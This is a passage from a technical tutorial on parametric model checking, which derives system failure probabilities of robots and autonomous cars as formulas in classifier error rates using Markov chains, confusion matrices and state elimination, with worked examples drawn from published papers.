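# Parametric model checking for sensitivity analysis: computing failure probability as a function of classifier error rates

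## From classifier errors to system failures: the background

Parametric model checking computes the probability that a system fails as a formula in which the unknown quantities remain as symbols. When a machine acts on the output of a classifier (a program, usually a neural network, that sorts sensor data into classes such as "obstacle" and "clear"), the unknown quantities are the classifier's error rates. Engineers can estimate those rates on test data, but they want to make a guarantee about the whole machine, for instance that a robot hits something on at most two crossings in a hundred. They can substitute the estimated rates into the formula to check whether the machine meets that guarantee.

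Parametric model checking is a branch of probabilistic model checking. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) describes the broader technique as an automated way to build probabilistic models and analyse them against specifications in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time.

### Why accuracy does not measure safety

Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, although errors differ in their consequences. Finer scores, such as recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, have the same problem. In an example from *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021), a detector that finds two of the four vehicles in a scene has a recall of 50 percent whether it misses the two nearest or the two farthest. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate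 Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes detection times in its score but warns that a good score does not guarantee a safe system, because the score covers only perception.

A robot can be safer with a less accurate classifier, as a simulation in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) shows. Fan and Lin gave a robot a neural network that predicts whether another robot is about to hit it. They trained the network on a narrow set of situations and then ran it on a much wider one. It was right 68.6 percent of the time, and the robot's safety score averaged 78.6 percent. When they replaced the network with random guessing, accuracy fell to 50.1 percent and safety rose to 81.2 percent, but the robot waited more. They do not break these averages down by type of error, but a worked example in the same paper suggests the reason. In that example,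 the network misses 92 percent of collisions after a change in the inputs, while random guessing misses only half. Collisions made up a quarter of the robot's encounters, so a network that never warned of a collision would have been 75 percent accurate.

The machine also acts many times, and its later decisions can correct an earlier error or make it worse. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) analyzes this for a car that has to stop at a certain spot if a pedestrian stands on the sidewalk there. At every step the classifier reports a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and the car changes its speed by at most one unit. With a pedestrian present, the example classifier reports "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with 2/15 and "nothing" with 3/15. A car that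 starts at the top speed of 10 can only just stop in time. It needs nine reports in a row that make it slow down, and then a correct one. The probability of this sequence is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09. (The printed value is 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) A slower car covers less ground per step, so it has more chances to correct an error.

A system can also be designed to benefit from repetition by taking a vote over several images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses such a vote, assuming that the classifier fails at random with the same probability on every image. Under this assumption, a classifier that misses 5 percent of signs in single images misses about 0.7 percent under a two-out-of-three vote. If the classifier misses the same odd-looking sign every time, voting does not help.

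### Markov chains and the probability of reaching failure

Following errors through a sequence of decisions requires a model that represents the order of events. The simplest is a Markov chain, which has a finite set of states and fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state.

A simplified version of Fan and Lin's robot at a crossing can be modelled as a chain with three states: *check*, *done* and *fail*. In *check*, the robot looks once and decides. With probability 0.72 it crosses safely and the chain moves to *done*. With probability 0.27 it waits, and the chain stays in *check* for another look. With probability 0.01 it drives into an obstacle, and the chain moves to *fail*. These probabilities sum to 1, as they must for every state. *Done* and *fail* are absorbing states, which the chain never leaves because each returns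 to itself with probability 1.

The risk per look is 1 percent, but the robot may look several times, and the quantity of interest is the probability of ever reaching *fail*, its reachability probability. Call it *x* when the chain starts in *check*. After one move the chain has failed, or has finished safely, or is back where it began with the same probability *x* ahead of it:

$$x = 0.01 \cdot 1 + 0.72 \cdot 0 + 0.27 \cdot x, \qquad x = \frac{0.01}{0.73} \approx 0.0137$$

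A larger chain has one such equation for each state. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm set up and solve these equations. Badithela and colleagues report successful analyses of chains with billions of states.

The user enters the query `P=? [F fail]` to get the probability (`P=?`) that the chain eventually (`F`, for "finally") reaches a state labelled *fail*, which is 0.0137 for the robot. Replacing `=?` with an upper limit turns the query into a safety claim that the probability of failure is at most that limit. `P<=0.02 [F fail]` is true of this robot and `P<=0.01 [F fail]` is false. A bound on the number of steps goes after the `F`, so `P=? [F<=2 fail]` gives the probability of failure within two moves, which is 0.01 + 0.27 × 0.01 = 0.0127. The bound matters for machines that have no natural end point. A robot that drove forever with a 1 percent risk at each step would eventually fail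 with probability 1, so the unbounded query would not be useful.

### From test counts to error rates

The 0.01 in the robot's chain combines how often an obstacle is present with how often the classifier overlooks one. Evidence about the overlooking comes from a confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each true class, how often the classifier reported each class. Before the inputs changed, Fan and Lin's network had this one:

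| True class | Reported "no collision" | Reported "collision" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 2,000 | 290 | 2,290 |
| Collision | 10 | 200 | 210 |

An error rate is the probability that the classifier reports a given wrong class when a given class is true, so one estimates it by dividing a count by its row total. The miss rate, the probability of failing to report something that is there, is 10/210, or 4.8 percent. The false-alarm rate, the probability of reporting something that is not there, is 290/2,290, or 12.7 percent. The accuracy is 88 percent.

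Dividing by the grand total instead is an easy mistake. Ten misses in 2,500 cases give 0.4 percent, which is meaningful as an unconditional probability. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) works with probabilities of this kind and contrasts them with rates conditional on the true class. But a chain like the robot's includes the frequency of obstacles separately, so entering 0.4 percent as the miss rate would count the rarity of collisions twice and understate the misses twelvefold. The layout of the table also needs checking, since Badithela and colleagues put the true classes in the columns.

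A subtler error is to use precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, as a transition probability. Precision depends on how common the class is as well as on the classifier's error rates. In the table, where 8.4 percent of cases are on a collision course, precision is 200/490, or 41 percent. In the Markov chain that Fan and Lin built for their robot, a nearby robot is on a collision course with probability 25 percent, and at that frequency the same network with the same error rates has a precision of 71 percent. If both classes were equally common, precision would be 88 percent. The precision formula in Badithela and colleagues' paper would give this value for every mix, because it leaves out how common the class is. Precision is also the wrong conditional probability for the chain, where the world is in some true state and then the classifier reports. The transition requires the probability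 of the report given the true state, whereas precision is the probability of the true state given the report.

Error rates carry over to a new mix of classes only if the inputs within each class still resemble the test inputs. Fog, for example, can raise the miss rate without making obstacles more common. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore estimates separate probabilities for each environment condition.

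A classifier with more than two classes has an error rate for each pair of a true class and a wrong output. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. They divided the aircraft's heading into three classes, which gives six error rates. The network classified 70 percent of 11,108 test images correctly, but its accuracy was 96 percent for one heading class and 52 percent for another.

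### Leaving the rates as symbols

A parametric Markov chain is a Markov chain in which some transition probabilities are expressions in unknown symbols, the parameters. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) gives the probability of a sensor misreading as a typical parameter. For the robot, let *m* be the miss rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, and suppose that an obstacle is present at each look with probability 0.2, independently of earlier looks. The robot crosses when the classifier reports "clear" and waits when it reports "obstacle". The transitions out of *check* are then:

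- to *fail*: 0.2*m* (an obstacle, and the classifier misses it)
- to *done*: 0.8(1 − *a*) (no obstacle, and no false alarm)
- back to *check*: 0.2(1 − *m*) + 0.8*a* (an alarm, true or false)

With *m* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.10 these expressions give the 0.01, 0.72 and 0.27 from before. Solving the same equation with the symbols in place yields

$$f(m,a) = \frac{0.2\,m}{0.2\,m + 0.8\,(1-a)} = \frac{m}{m + 4(1-a)}$$

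The failure-probability function gives the probability of ever reaching a failure state for each value of the parameters. For a finite chain, it is always a rational function (a ratio of two polynomials). Larger chains need a systematic procedure such as state elimination, which removes states one at a time and redirects their transitions.

The formula can give different failure probabilities for classifiers that are equally accurate. At this crossing, a classifier with a miss rate of 5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent is right 91 percent of the time, and so is one with a miss rate of 25 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The failure probability is 1.4 percent with the first and 6.2 percent with the second. False alarms also raise the risk, because each one makes the robot wait and look again, which creates another chance of a miss. If the first classifier had a false-alarm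 rate of 50 percent and the same miss rate, the failure probability would be 2.4 percent.

### Which values are admissible

The formula is valid only for parameter values that produce a proper Markov chain. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2019) calls values well-defined if the probabilities out of every state lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The robot's three expressions sum to 1 whatever *m* and *a* are, so both rates only need to lie between 0 and 1. With three classes, this is not enough, because error rates of 0.6 and 0.7 for the same true class are each possible but together would leave a probability of −0.3 for the correct answer.

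Values are graph-preserving if they also leave every transition in the model with a probability above zero. If the classifier raises an alarm at every clear crossing (*a* = 1), the transition to *done* has probability zero, and the robot keeps looking until it fails. The failure probability is then 1 for any miss rate above zero. If the miss rate is also zero, the robot waits forever and never fails, while the formula gives 0/0. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022) note in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* that the function is continuous, and so has no such jumps, for chains without cycles. In general it is only lower semi-continuous, so its value at a point may lie below the values nearby but not above them.

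In the TaxiNet table, one cell is zero because the network assigned none of the 2,101 images from one heading class to a certain wrong class. An analyst who copies that zero into the chain accidentally deletes a transition based on a finite sample.

### One answer, a table or a formula

An ordinary model checker needs a number for every rate and returns one probability. If the estimated miss rate is wrong, that probability describes a different system from the one being analysed. Junges and colleagues call sampling rates this way "very restrictive", since each run covers only one combination of values.

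The obvious remedy is to repeat the run for many values and tabulate the results. The cost grows quickly: ten values for each of TaxiNet's six heading error rates make a million runs. A table also leaves gaps between its entries, and the gaps can matter. Junges and colleagues' running example is a die that a program imitates by tossing two coins, with probabilities *p* and *q* of heads. The probability of throwing a two is

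$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

With *q* at 0.5, the claim that a two comes up at most 15 percent of the time holds at *p* = 0.1, where the probability is 4.7 percent, and at *p* = 0.9, where it is 8.2 percent. It fails at *p* = 0.5, where the probability is 16.7 percent, so a table with only the first two entries would wrongly support it. This happens because *p* appears on several transitions, and raising it makes a two more likely from one state and less likely from another. An interval Markov chain loses this dependence between transitions because it bounds each transition probability separately.

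A formula holds for all admissible parameter values. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) attributes the practical advantage to dividing the work into two steps. The tool derives the formula once, and the user substitutes values whenever new estimates arrive. This helps only if the formula is small enough to derive and evaluate, as it clearly is for the robot.

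*Efficient Parametric Model Checking Using Domain Knowledge* (Calinescu, Paterson and Johnson, 2018) lists several uses for such expressions. For a safety claim, these uses amount to answering three questions. The first is how likely the system is to fail if the estimated error rates are right. Substituting the rates into the formula gives 1.4 percent for the robot. The second is how wrong an estimate can be before the claim fails, which is found by setting the formula equal to the limit and solving for the rate. If the limit is 2 percent and the false-alarm rate stays at 10 percent, the miss rate can rise from 5 to about 7.3 percent, a small margin for a rate estimated from a test set. The third is which rate matters most, which is found from the slopes of the formula. Near the estimate, one more percentage point of misses adds about 0.27 points to the failure probability, 18 times as much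 as one more point of false alarms. The ratio of the slopes is (1 − *a*)/*m*, so at this crossing misses matter more than false alarms for any classifier whose two error rates add up to less than 1, meaning any classifier that does better than guessing.

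## Building a model with error rates as parameters

The crossing robot's chain has three states, few enough to write down by hand. For a machine with hundreds of states, engineers describe the world, the classifier, the controller and the machine's movements separately, and a program combines the four descriptions into one chain.

*Probabilistic Analysis of Correctness of High-Level Robot Behavior with Sensor Error* (Johnson and Kress-Gazit, 2011) studies robots with controllers generated automatically from a list of requirements. Such a controller is guaranteed to meet its requirements if sensing and movement are perfect. The paper drops the assumption of perfect sensing and computes the probability that the robot still meets its requirements. It expresses this probability as a function of the model's parameters, except in large examples, where it computes numerical values instead. In three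 examples, it finds counterintuitive effects of sensor error. The car that Badithela and colleagues analysed also shows a counterintuitive effect, since mistaking a pedestrian for an object does no harm until the last moment before the car has to stop.

### The failure event and the time horizon

The modeler defines the failure event first, because it determines what the states must record. In the example from Badithela and colleagues, the car drives along a road of 65 cells, and a pedestrian may stand beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is present, must not stop in cell 56 otherwise, and must never stop in an earlier cell. Each requirement has its own failure event. An error that makes the car brake can prevent a missed stop in one situation and cause a needless stop in another.

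If an analyst counts only collisions as failures, a machine that never moves will have a very low failure probability. The analyst can avoid this by also counting needless stops as failures, as these requirements do, or by adding a second query for the probability that the machine finishes its job.

The car example needs no time limit, because the car either stops in cell 56 or drives past it, and nothing later changes the outcome. For a delivery robot that works all day, the analysis needs a time limit, so the length of a step matters. If the robot decides twice a second, an hour of operation is 7,200 steps.

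### States, controller and dynamics

A state must include everything that affects the next move. For the car, that includes its cell and speed, which have 715 combinations with 65 cells and speeds from 0 to 10. The state must also include the true class of whatever is on the sidewalk, since the classifier's error rates depend on it. In this example the true class never changes during a run, so Badithela and colleagues build a separate chain for each class. Anyone who knows how common the classes are can average the three results, weighted by those frequencies. If the true class can change during a run, the chain must include those changes and their probabilities, such as the 0.2 probability of an obstacle each time the crossing robot looks.

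The state needs to include past reports only if the controller uses them. A controller that votes over the last three two-class reports has to remember the previous two, so a model that leaves them out describes a different controller. Including them makes the chain up to four times as large.

The controller is a table that assigns an action to each combination of report and machine state. When the classifier reports an object, the car slows by one unit per step until it reaches speed 1, then keeps that speed. When the classifier reports nothing, the car speeds up by one unit per step until it reaches its top speed. When the classifier reports a pedestrian, the car follows a plan, computed by a synthesis program, that stops it in cell 56. The dynamics are a second table, which assigns a next state to each state and action. At every step, the car moves forward by as many cells as its current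 speed.

A controller designed for perfect sensing may have gaps in its table. For example, a robot may enter a doorway because its sensor reports an open door, and the next report may be "closed". If the designers assumed that doors never close on the robot, they may have written no rule for this case. The modeller then has to find out what the real software does. Until then, the cautious choice is to send the chain to the failure state.

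### A random map in place of the classifier

A small Markov chain cannot represent a camera and a neural network directly, so modellers usually replace them with a random map, a table that gives the probability of each report for each true state. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* uses one map for the sensor and the network together, with probabilities that come from recorded sensor readings. The modeller does not need to look inside the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues built their map for the taxiing aircraft by running the network on test images for every state and counting how often it gave each answer.

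The map can also use numerical errors instead of a table of classes. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, model a perception system's error as a random number added to the true value, with a distribution that may differ from state to state. To use such errors in a finite Markov chain, a modeller would sort them into a finite number of classes.

The model leaves out the images, so the chain draws each new report using the row of probabilities for the current true state. The model therefore assumes that successive errors are independent given the true state, but real images can violate this assumption.

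### Composing the parts

The algorithm of Badithela and colleagues builds the chain with two nested loops. It takes each state in turn and goes through the possible reports. For each report, it looks up the state to which the controller and the dynamics take the car, finds the report's probability in the confusion matrix, and adds that probability to the transition between the two states. As an equation,

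$$P(s,s') = \sum_{y\,:\,K(s,y)=s'} C(y,x)$$

where *x* is the true class, *C*(*y*, *x*) is the probability of report *y* when the true class is *x*, and *K*(*s*, *y*) is the state that follows *s* after report *y*. The sum collects all reports that trigger the same move. Two states of the car show how this works when a pedestrian is present and the top speed is 10:

| Report | Probability | Next state from cell 1 at speed 10 | Next state from cell 55 at speed 1 |
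|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | Cell 11, speed 9 | Cell 56, speed 0 |
| Object | 2/15 | Cell 11, speed 9 | Cell 56, speed 1 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | Cell 11, speed 10 | Cell 56, speed 2 |

In cell 1, the reports "pedestrian" and "object" both make the car brake, so the chain has one transition with probability 12/15 and another with probability 3/15. In cell 55, the three reports lead to three different states, and only "pedestrian" makes the car stop. The algorithm must add the probabilities of reports that lead to the same state. If it overwrote the earlier entry for cell 1, it would keep 2/15 and lose 10/15, and the probabilities out of that state would no longer sum to 1.

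A car that brakes at every step from speed 10 covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, which is exactly the distance from cell 1 to cell 56. One report of "nothing" is therefore enough to make it overshoot. Let *o* be the rate at which the classifier reports a pedestrian as an object, and *n* the rate at which it reports a pedestrian as nothing. The car has to avoid "nothing" nine times and then receive a correct report, so

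$$P(\text{stop}) = (1-n)^9\,(1-o-n), \qquad f(o,n) = 1-(1-n)^9\,(1-o-n)$$

With *o* = 2/15 and *n* = 3/15, this gives the earlier stopping probability of about 0.09. The rate *o* appears only in the last factor because, until the car reaches speed 1, mistaking the pedestrian for an object makes it brake just as a correct report would. The rate *n* appears in all ten factors. Near the example values, a small rise in *n* lowers the probability of stopping 8.5 times as much as an equal rise in *o*.

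At a top speed of 1, the outcome depends only on the report in cell 55. The car stops for a pedestrian with probability 10/15, which is the classifier's recall, and for an object with probability 2/15.

### Precision and recall

Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's precision and recall for pedestrians, with the car's top speed set to 5, and computed the results with Storm. As recall rose and precision fell, the car became more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when the sidewalk held an object or was empty. They conclude that maximising either score cannot satisfy all the requirements, although developers of safety-critical systems typically favour recall. This conclusion depends on which events count as failures. If only missed pedestrians counted, the precision-recall pairs with the highest recall would perform best.

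To run this comparison, they had to fill in nine matrix entries from two numbers. They did so by assumption, and one of the assumptions was that the classifier's misses divide equally between "object" and "nothing". They point out that many other matrices would fit the same precision and recall. For the car that starts at speed 10, the division of the misses matters more than anything else about them. Every classifier in the following table has a recall of two thirds:

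| Misses reported as "object" | Misses reported as "nothing" | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 66.7% |
| Half | Half | 12.9% |
| Two fifths (the example matrix) | Three fifths | 8.9% |
| None | All | 1.7% |

### Choosing the parameters

The most detailed choice gives every wrong entry of the confusion matrix its own symbol. A classifier with *K* classes then has *K*(*K* − 1) parameters, which makes 6 for three classes and 90 for ten. Many of those 90 rates would rest on a handful of errors in the test data, and a formula with 90 symbols may be too large to compute. Even this choice hides differences within a class. The car's formula contains the same *n* in all ten factors, as if the classifier saw a pedestrian 56 cells away as well as one 2 cells away. If distance matters, the modeller can use one rate for far pedestrians and another for near ones. With a change of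 rate after the fifth report, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{stop}) = (1-n_{\text{far}})^5\,(1-n_{\text{near}})^4\,(1-o_{\text{near}}-n_{\text{near}})$$

A coarser choice uses one parameter per true class, the total rate *e* at which the classifier gets that class wrong, and divides it among the wrong reports in fixed proportions. This keeps misses and false alarms separate but doesn't show which wrong report the classifier gives. The analyst usually takes the proportions from the test data. For the car they are two fifths and three fifths, and the formula becomes (1 − 0.6*e*)⁹(1 − *e*). The formula is valid only if a better or worse classifier would divide its misses in the same proportions. A new network that more often mistook pedestrians for empty sidewalk could have the same *e* and a much higher failure probability.

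Using one error rate for all classes also removes the distinction between misses and false alarms. At the crossing, setting both rates to *e* turns the failure-probability function into *e*/(4 − 3*e*). The two crossing classifiers that are both wrong 9 percent of the time have failure probabilities of 1.4 and 6.2 percent, but this formula gives 2.4 percent for both. A shared rate also cannot represent the most common adjustment to a classifier, a change of threshold that lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate.

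Perception errors of the same size can have very different effects. Corso and colleagues give the example of a controller that has to keep a pendulum upright. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side. If the perception system overestimates the lean by 0.2 radians, the controller still pushes the pendulum back towards upright. If the system underestimates it by the same amount, the pendulum appears upright and the controller does nothing. A model with a single rate for errors of size 0.2 would treat these two cases as equal. Corso and colleagues then trained two networks on 10,000 examples each, one to minimise the size of its errors and one with an added penalty for risky errors. The pendulum stayed within its safe range for an average of 234 out of a possible 500 steps with the first network and 492 with the second.

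If two wrong reports for the same true class trigger the same move in every state, the chain depends only on the sum of their rates, so one parameter for the sum is enough. In the car example, "pedestrian" and "object" don't quite meet this condition, because they trigger the same move at high speed but different moves in cell 55. A wrong report that triggers the correct move in every state needs no parameter.

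Separate symbols can make the computed range of failure probabilities too wide, even where the data would support them. Suppose that the near and far rates are really one rate, known to lie between 0.1 and 0.3. A model with two symbols also allows a near rate of 0.3 with a far rate of 0.1, which cannot occur. Such extra combinations can widen the range but never narrow it, so the result is safe but may be too pessimistic to support a true claim.

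Some numbers that a designer can vary are part of the chain's structure rather than parameters. *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains* (Gainer, Hahn and Schewe, 2018) gives the example of a computer that joins a network and picks an address. The computer asks the network several times whether the address is taken. If it is, each question fails to reveal this with the same probability *p*, which is a parameter on the transitions for every question. The number of questions is part of the structure, because one more question adds a state. So are the number of images in a vote and the top speed of the car. Changing any of these structural numbers means building a new chain and deriving a new formula.

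### Keeping the probabilities valid

The simplest way to make the report probabilities for each true class sum to 1 is to use parameters only for the error rates and write the probability of a correct report as the remainder. For a pedestrian, the three probabilities are *o*, *n* and 1 − *o* − *n*. The modeller must still require that *o* and *n* are not negative and that *o* + *n* is at most 1. The values that meet these constraints form a triangle, but many analyses assume a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. If the upper bounds add up to more than 1, the box includes error rates that no classifier can have.

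Another pair of parameters avoids this problem. Let *e* be the total error rate for the class and *w* the share of its errors that the classifier reports as "object". The entries are then *we*, (1 − *w*)*e* and 1 − *e*, and any *e* and *w* between 0 and 1 give a valid chain. Products such as *we* make the formula longer, but the definition that Gainer and colleagues use permits any ratio of two polynomials as a transition probability.

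Badithela and colleagues use precision and recall as parameters. These also give entries that sum to 1, but not for every pair of values. Under their construction, a recall of 0.9 with a precision below about 0.31 gives negative probabilities.

Because the probability of a correct report is written as the remainder, the formula's slope for *n* describes a classifier that starts to overlook pedestrians it used to recognise. If the extra reports of "nothing" instead came from pedestrians it used to report as objects, *o* would fall as *n* rises, and the effect on the car would be about 12 percent smaller.

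### Adding errors to an existing model

Many projects already have a Markov model of their machine that assumes perfect perception. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that automatically adds classifier errors to such a model. The machine, the perception and the controller must take turns in the original model. DeepDECS adds the reported class to every state. At the perception turn, it multiplies the original transition probability by the matching entry of the confusion matrix. At the controller's turn, it makes the decision depend only on the reported class, not the true one. It then searches for a controller that meets the requirements under those errors.

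A modeller who adds the errors by hand can easily break that last rule, because the perfect-perception controller reads the true class. If one of the controller's decision rules is left unchanged, it still uses the true class, and the computed failure probability is too low. Calinescu and colleagues also prove that if no controller with perfect perception meets a requirement, no controller with an error-prone classifier does either, so checking the simpler perfect-perception model first can save work.

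In one example, a robot may meet another moving agent at a waypoint. The agent is nearby with probability 0.8, and if so, it is on a collision course with probability 0.25. The controller receives the network's answer and the result of a check, which passes when the network's confidence is at least 0.8. For each true class, the controller can therefore receive four different reports, since the network can answer "collision" or "no collision" and the check can pass or fail. In 49,000 test cases, the network raised false alarms in 5 percent of the harmless cases that passed the check and in 50 percent of those that failed it, so it makes sense for the controller to treat alarms that pass the check differently from those that fail it.

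Extra reports of this kind make it easier to divide by the wrong total. The general formula in the paper divides each count by all test cases of the true class, which is correct. The worked example divides by the cases that passed the check or by those that failed it, so the four probabilities for a collision course add up to 2. With the correct total of 5,621 collision cases, they are:

- "collision", check passed: 0.41
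- "no collision", check passed: 0.03
- "collision", check failed: 0.50
- "no collision", check failed: 0.06

DeepDECS treats the error rates as fixed numbers and leaves the controller's decisions as symbols, such as the probability of waiting after each report. Fan and Lin extended it to robots that compute a new controller during operation, after an update of the network has changed the confusion matrix. Sensitivity analysis reverses the roles, with a fixed controller and the error rates as symbols. Suppose that the robot ignores the confidence check, waits after every alarm and otherwise drives on. With miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *a*, the probability *c* of a collision at the waypoint satisfies

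$$c = 0.2\,m + \bigl(0.2\,(1-m) + 0.6\,a\bigr)\,c, \qquad c(m,a) = \frac{m}{4+m-3a}$$

The test data give a miss rate of 9.5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 22.4 percent, and with these values *c* is 2.8 percent.

Taking turns affects the time limit, which counts transitions rather than looks. In this model, a look that ends in waiting takes five transitions: the robot looks for the agent, checks it, receives a report, decides, and goes back to the start. A query about the first 20 looks therefore needs a limit of about 100 transitions.

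Before leaving any error rates as symbols, the modeller should run the finished model with all of them set to zero, where the right answer is usually obvious. For example, a robot that sees perfectly and waits whenever it is on a collision course should never collide. But the perfect-perception code printed in the paper by Calinescu and colleagues gives this robot a collision probability of 25 percent. The variable for the other agent's course starts at "on collision course", and the code counts a collision whenever the robot drives on while the variable has that value. If no agent is nearby when the robot first looks, it drives on before the variable is updated, and the model records a collision with an absent agent. Counting a collision only when an agent is present reduces the probability to zero.

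## Deriving the formula

To get a formula for the probability of failure, we solve the model with the error rates left as symbols. The delivery robot in this section can fail in two ways, and its Markov chain is small enough to solve by hand. For larger chains, a tool repeats the same few operations.

### The delivery robot

At each step of its route, the robot meets an obstacle with probability *h*. The classifier misses the obstacle with probability *a*, and then the robot collides with it. Otherwise the robot waits for the obstacle to go away and drives on. When there is no obstacle, the classifier raises a false alarm with probability *b*, and the robot stops suddenly. Someone behind then runs into it with probability *r*, and otherwise it drives on. When there is neither an obstacle nor an alarm, the robot arrives with probability *g* and otherwise drives on. (Here *a* is the miss rate,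 whereas in the crossing robot's formula it was the false-alarm rate.)

Collisions and impacts from behind both count as failures here, so a false alarm can cause a failure directly. At the crossing, a false alarm only gave the robot another chance to miss an obstacle.

Let *x* be the probability that the robot ever fails, starting from a moment when it is driving. A step can go six ways:

| Event | Probability | Failure probability afterwards |
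|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacle, collision | *ha* | 1 |
| Detected obstacle, robot waits | *h*(1 − *a*) | *x* |
| False alarm, impact from behind | (1 − *h*)*br* | 1 |
| False alarm, no impact | (1 − *h*)*b*(1 − *r*) | *x* |
| No alarm, arrival | (1 − *h*)(1 − *b*)*g* | 0 |
| No alarm, still on the way | (1 − *h*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *g*) | *x* |

Multiplying the two columns row by row and adding the results gives the equation

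$$x = ha + (1-h)br + \bigl[h(1-a) + (1-h)b(1-r) + (1-h)(1-b)(1-g)\bigr]\,x$$

The six probabilities sum to 1, so the bracket equals 1 minus the three probabilities outside it. Moving the bracket to the left-hand side and dividing leaves

$$F(a,b) = \frac{ha + (1-h)br}{ha + (1-h)\bigl(br + (1-b)g\bigr)}$$

The numerator is the probability that a step ends in failure, and the denominator is the probability that a step ends the trip, either by failure or by arrival.

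With *h* = 0.01, *r* = 0.001, *g* = 0.1, a miss rate of 2 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the numerator is 0.0002495 and the denominator is 0.0942995. *F* is therefore about 0.00265, or one failure in roughly 380 deliveries. Missed obstacles contribute 0.0002 to the numerator, so they cause about 80 percent of the failures.

### Limiting cases

Extreme values of *a* and *b* provide a quick check on the algebra. With *a* = *b* = 0 the classifier is perfect and the formula gives 0. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 the robot detects no obstacles, and the formula gives *h*/(*h* + (1 − *h*)*g*), or about 9 percent. This is low because obstacles are rare and the trip is short. With *b* = 1 the robot stops suddenly at every clear step and can never arrive. The numerator and denominator are then equal, so *F* is 1, which is correct because a robot that keeps taking a risk forever will eventually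 fail.

If *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *r* = 0, the delivery robot drives forever. Its true failure probability is 0, as the crossing robot's was when it waited forever, but the formula again gives 0/0. Hahn, Hermanns and Zhang (2010) prove in *Probabilistic reachability for parametric Markov models* that their derivation method is correct for all parameter values that keep failure reachable from every state in the prepared model. The values above violate this condition. A perfect classifier (*a* = *b* = 0) violates it too, but the robot still arrives, so the denominator stays above zero and the formula gives the correct answer.

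Simplifying the formula can hide such an exception. If an engineer sets *b* to 1 before deriving the formula, the numerator and denominator both become *ha* + (1 − *h*)*r*, and a tool that cancels common factors returns the constant 1. This is correct unless *a* and *r* are both zero, when the true value is 0, but the result does not show that exception. An analyst who wants to use a rate of exactly 0 or 1 should therefore put that number into the model and check that model separately.

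### Removing states one at a time

The table packs each step into a single row of events. A modelling tool usually receives a more detailed chain in which the world, the classifier and the robot move in turn. For the delivery robot, that chain has seven states:

- *drive* leads to *obstacle* with probability *h* and to *clear* with 1 − *h*
- *obstacle* leads to *fail* with probability *a* and back to *drive* with 1 − *a*
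- *clear* leads to *brake* with probability *b* and to *cruise* with 1 − *b*
- *brake* leads to *fail* with probability *r* and back to *drive* with 1 − *r*
- *cruise* leads to *done* with probability *g* and back to *drive* with 1 − *g*
- *fail* and *done* are absorbing

State elimination shrinks this chain without changing the probability of reaching *fail*. To remove a state *u*, take every state *s* that leads to *u* and every state *t* to which *u* leads, and replace the probability of moving from *s* to *t* by

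$$p(s,t) + \frac{p(s,u)\,p(u,t)}{1-p(u,u)}$$

The first term is the direct transition, if there is one. The fraction covers the detour through *u*, in which the chain moves from *s* to *u*, takes *u*'s self-loop zero or more times, and then moves to *t*. Summing over the number of loops gives the geometric series 1 + *p*(*u*,*u*) + *p*(*u*,*u*)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *p*(*u*,*u*)). If the self-loop has probability 1, the chain never leaves *u* and the rule would divide by zero.

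Applied to the robot, the rule gives these steps:

1. Removing *obstacle* creates a transition from *drive* to *fail* with probability *ha* and a self-loop on *drive* with probability *h*(1 − *a*).
2. Removing *brake* creates transitions from *clear* to *fail* with probability *br* and from *clear* to *drive* with probability *b*(1 − *r*).
3. Removing *cruise* creates a transition from *clear* to *done* with probability (1 − *b*)*g* and adds (1 − *b*)(1 − *g*) to the transition from *clear* to *drive*.
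4. Removing *clear* adds (1 − *h*)*br* to the transition from *drive* to *fail*. It also creates a transition from *drive* to *done* with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *b*)*g* and enlarges the self-loop on *drive*.

Only *drive*, *fail* and *done* remain. The starting state, *drive*, has to stay, but its self-loop can be removed by dividing the probabilities of its other outgoing transitions by 1 minus the loop's probability. The transition from *drive* to *fail* then has probability *F*(*a*,*b*).

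Every cycle in this chain passes through *drive*, so no self-loop appeared on a state that was about to go. An example from Junges and colleagues has a loop in the middle. From the start, a chain moves to *left* with probability *p* and otherwise to *right*. From *left* it moves to *right* with probability *q* and otherwise wins. From *right* it moves to *left* with probability *q* and otherwise loses. Removing *right* gives *left* a self-loop with probability *q*², for the trip to *right* and back. Removing *left* then gives the probability of winning:

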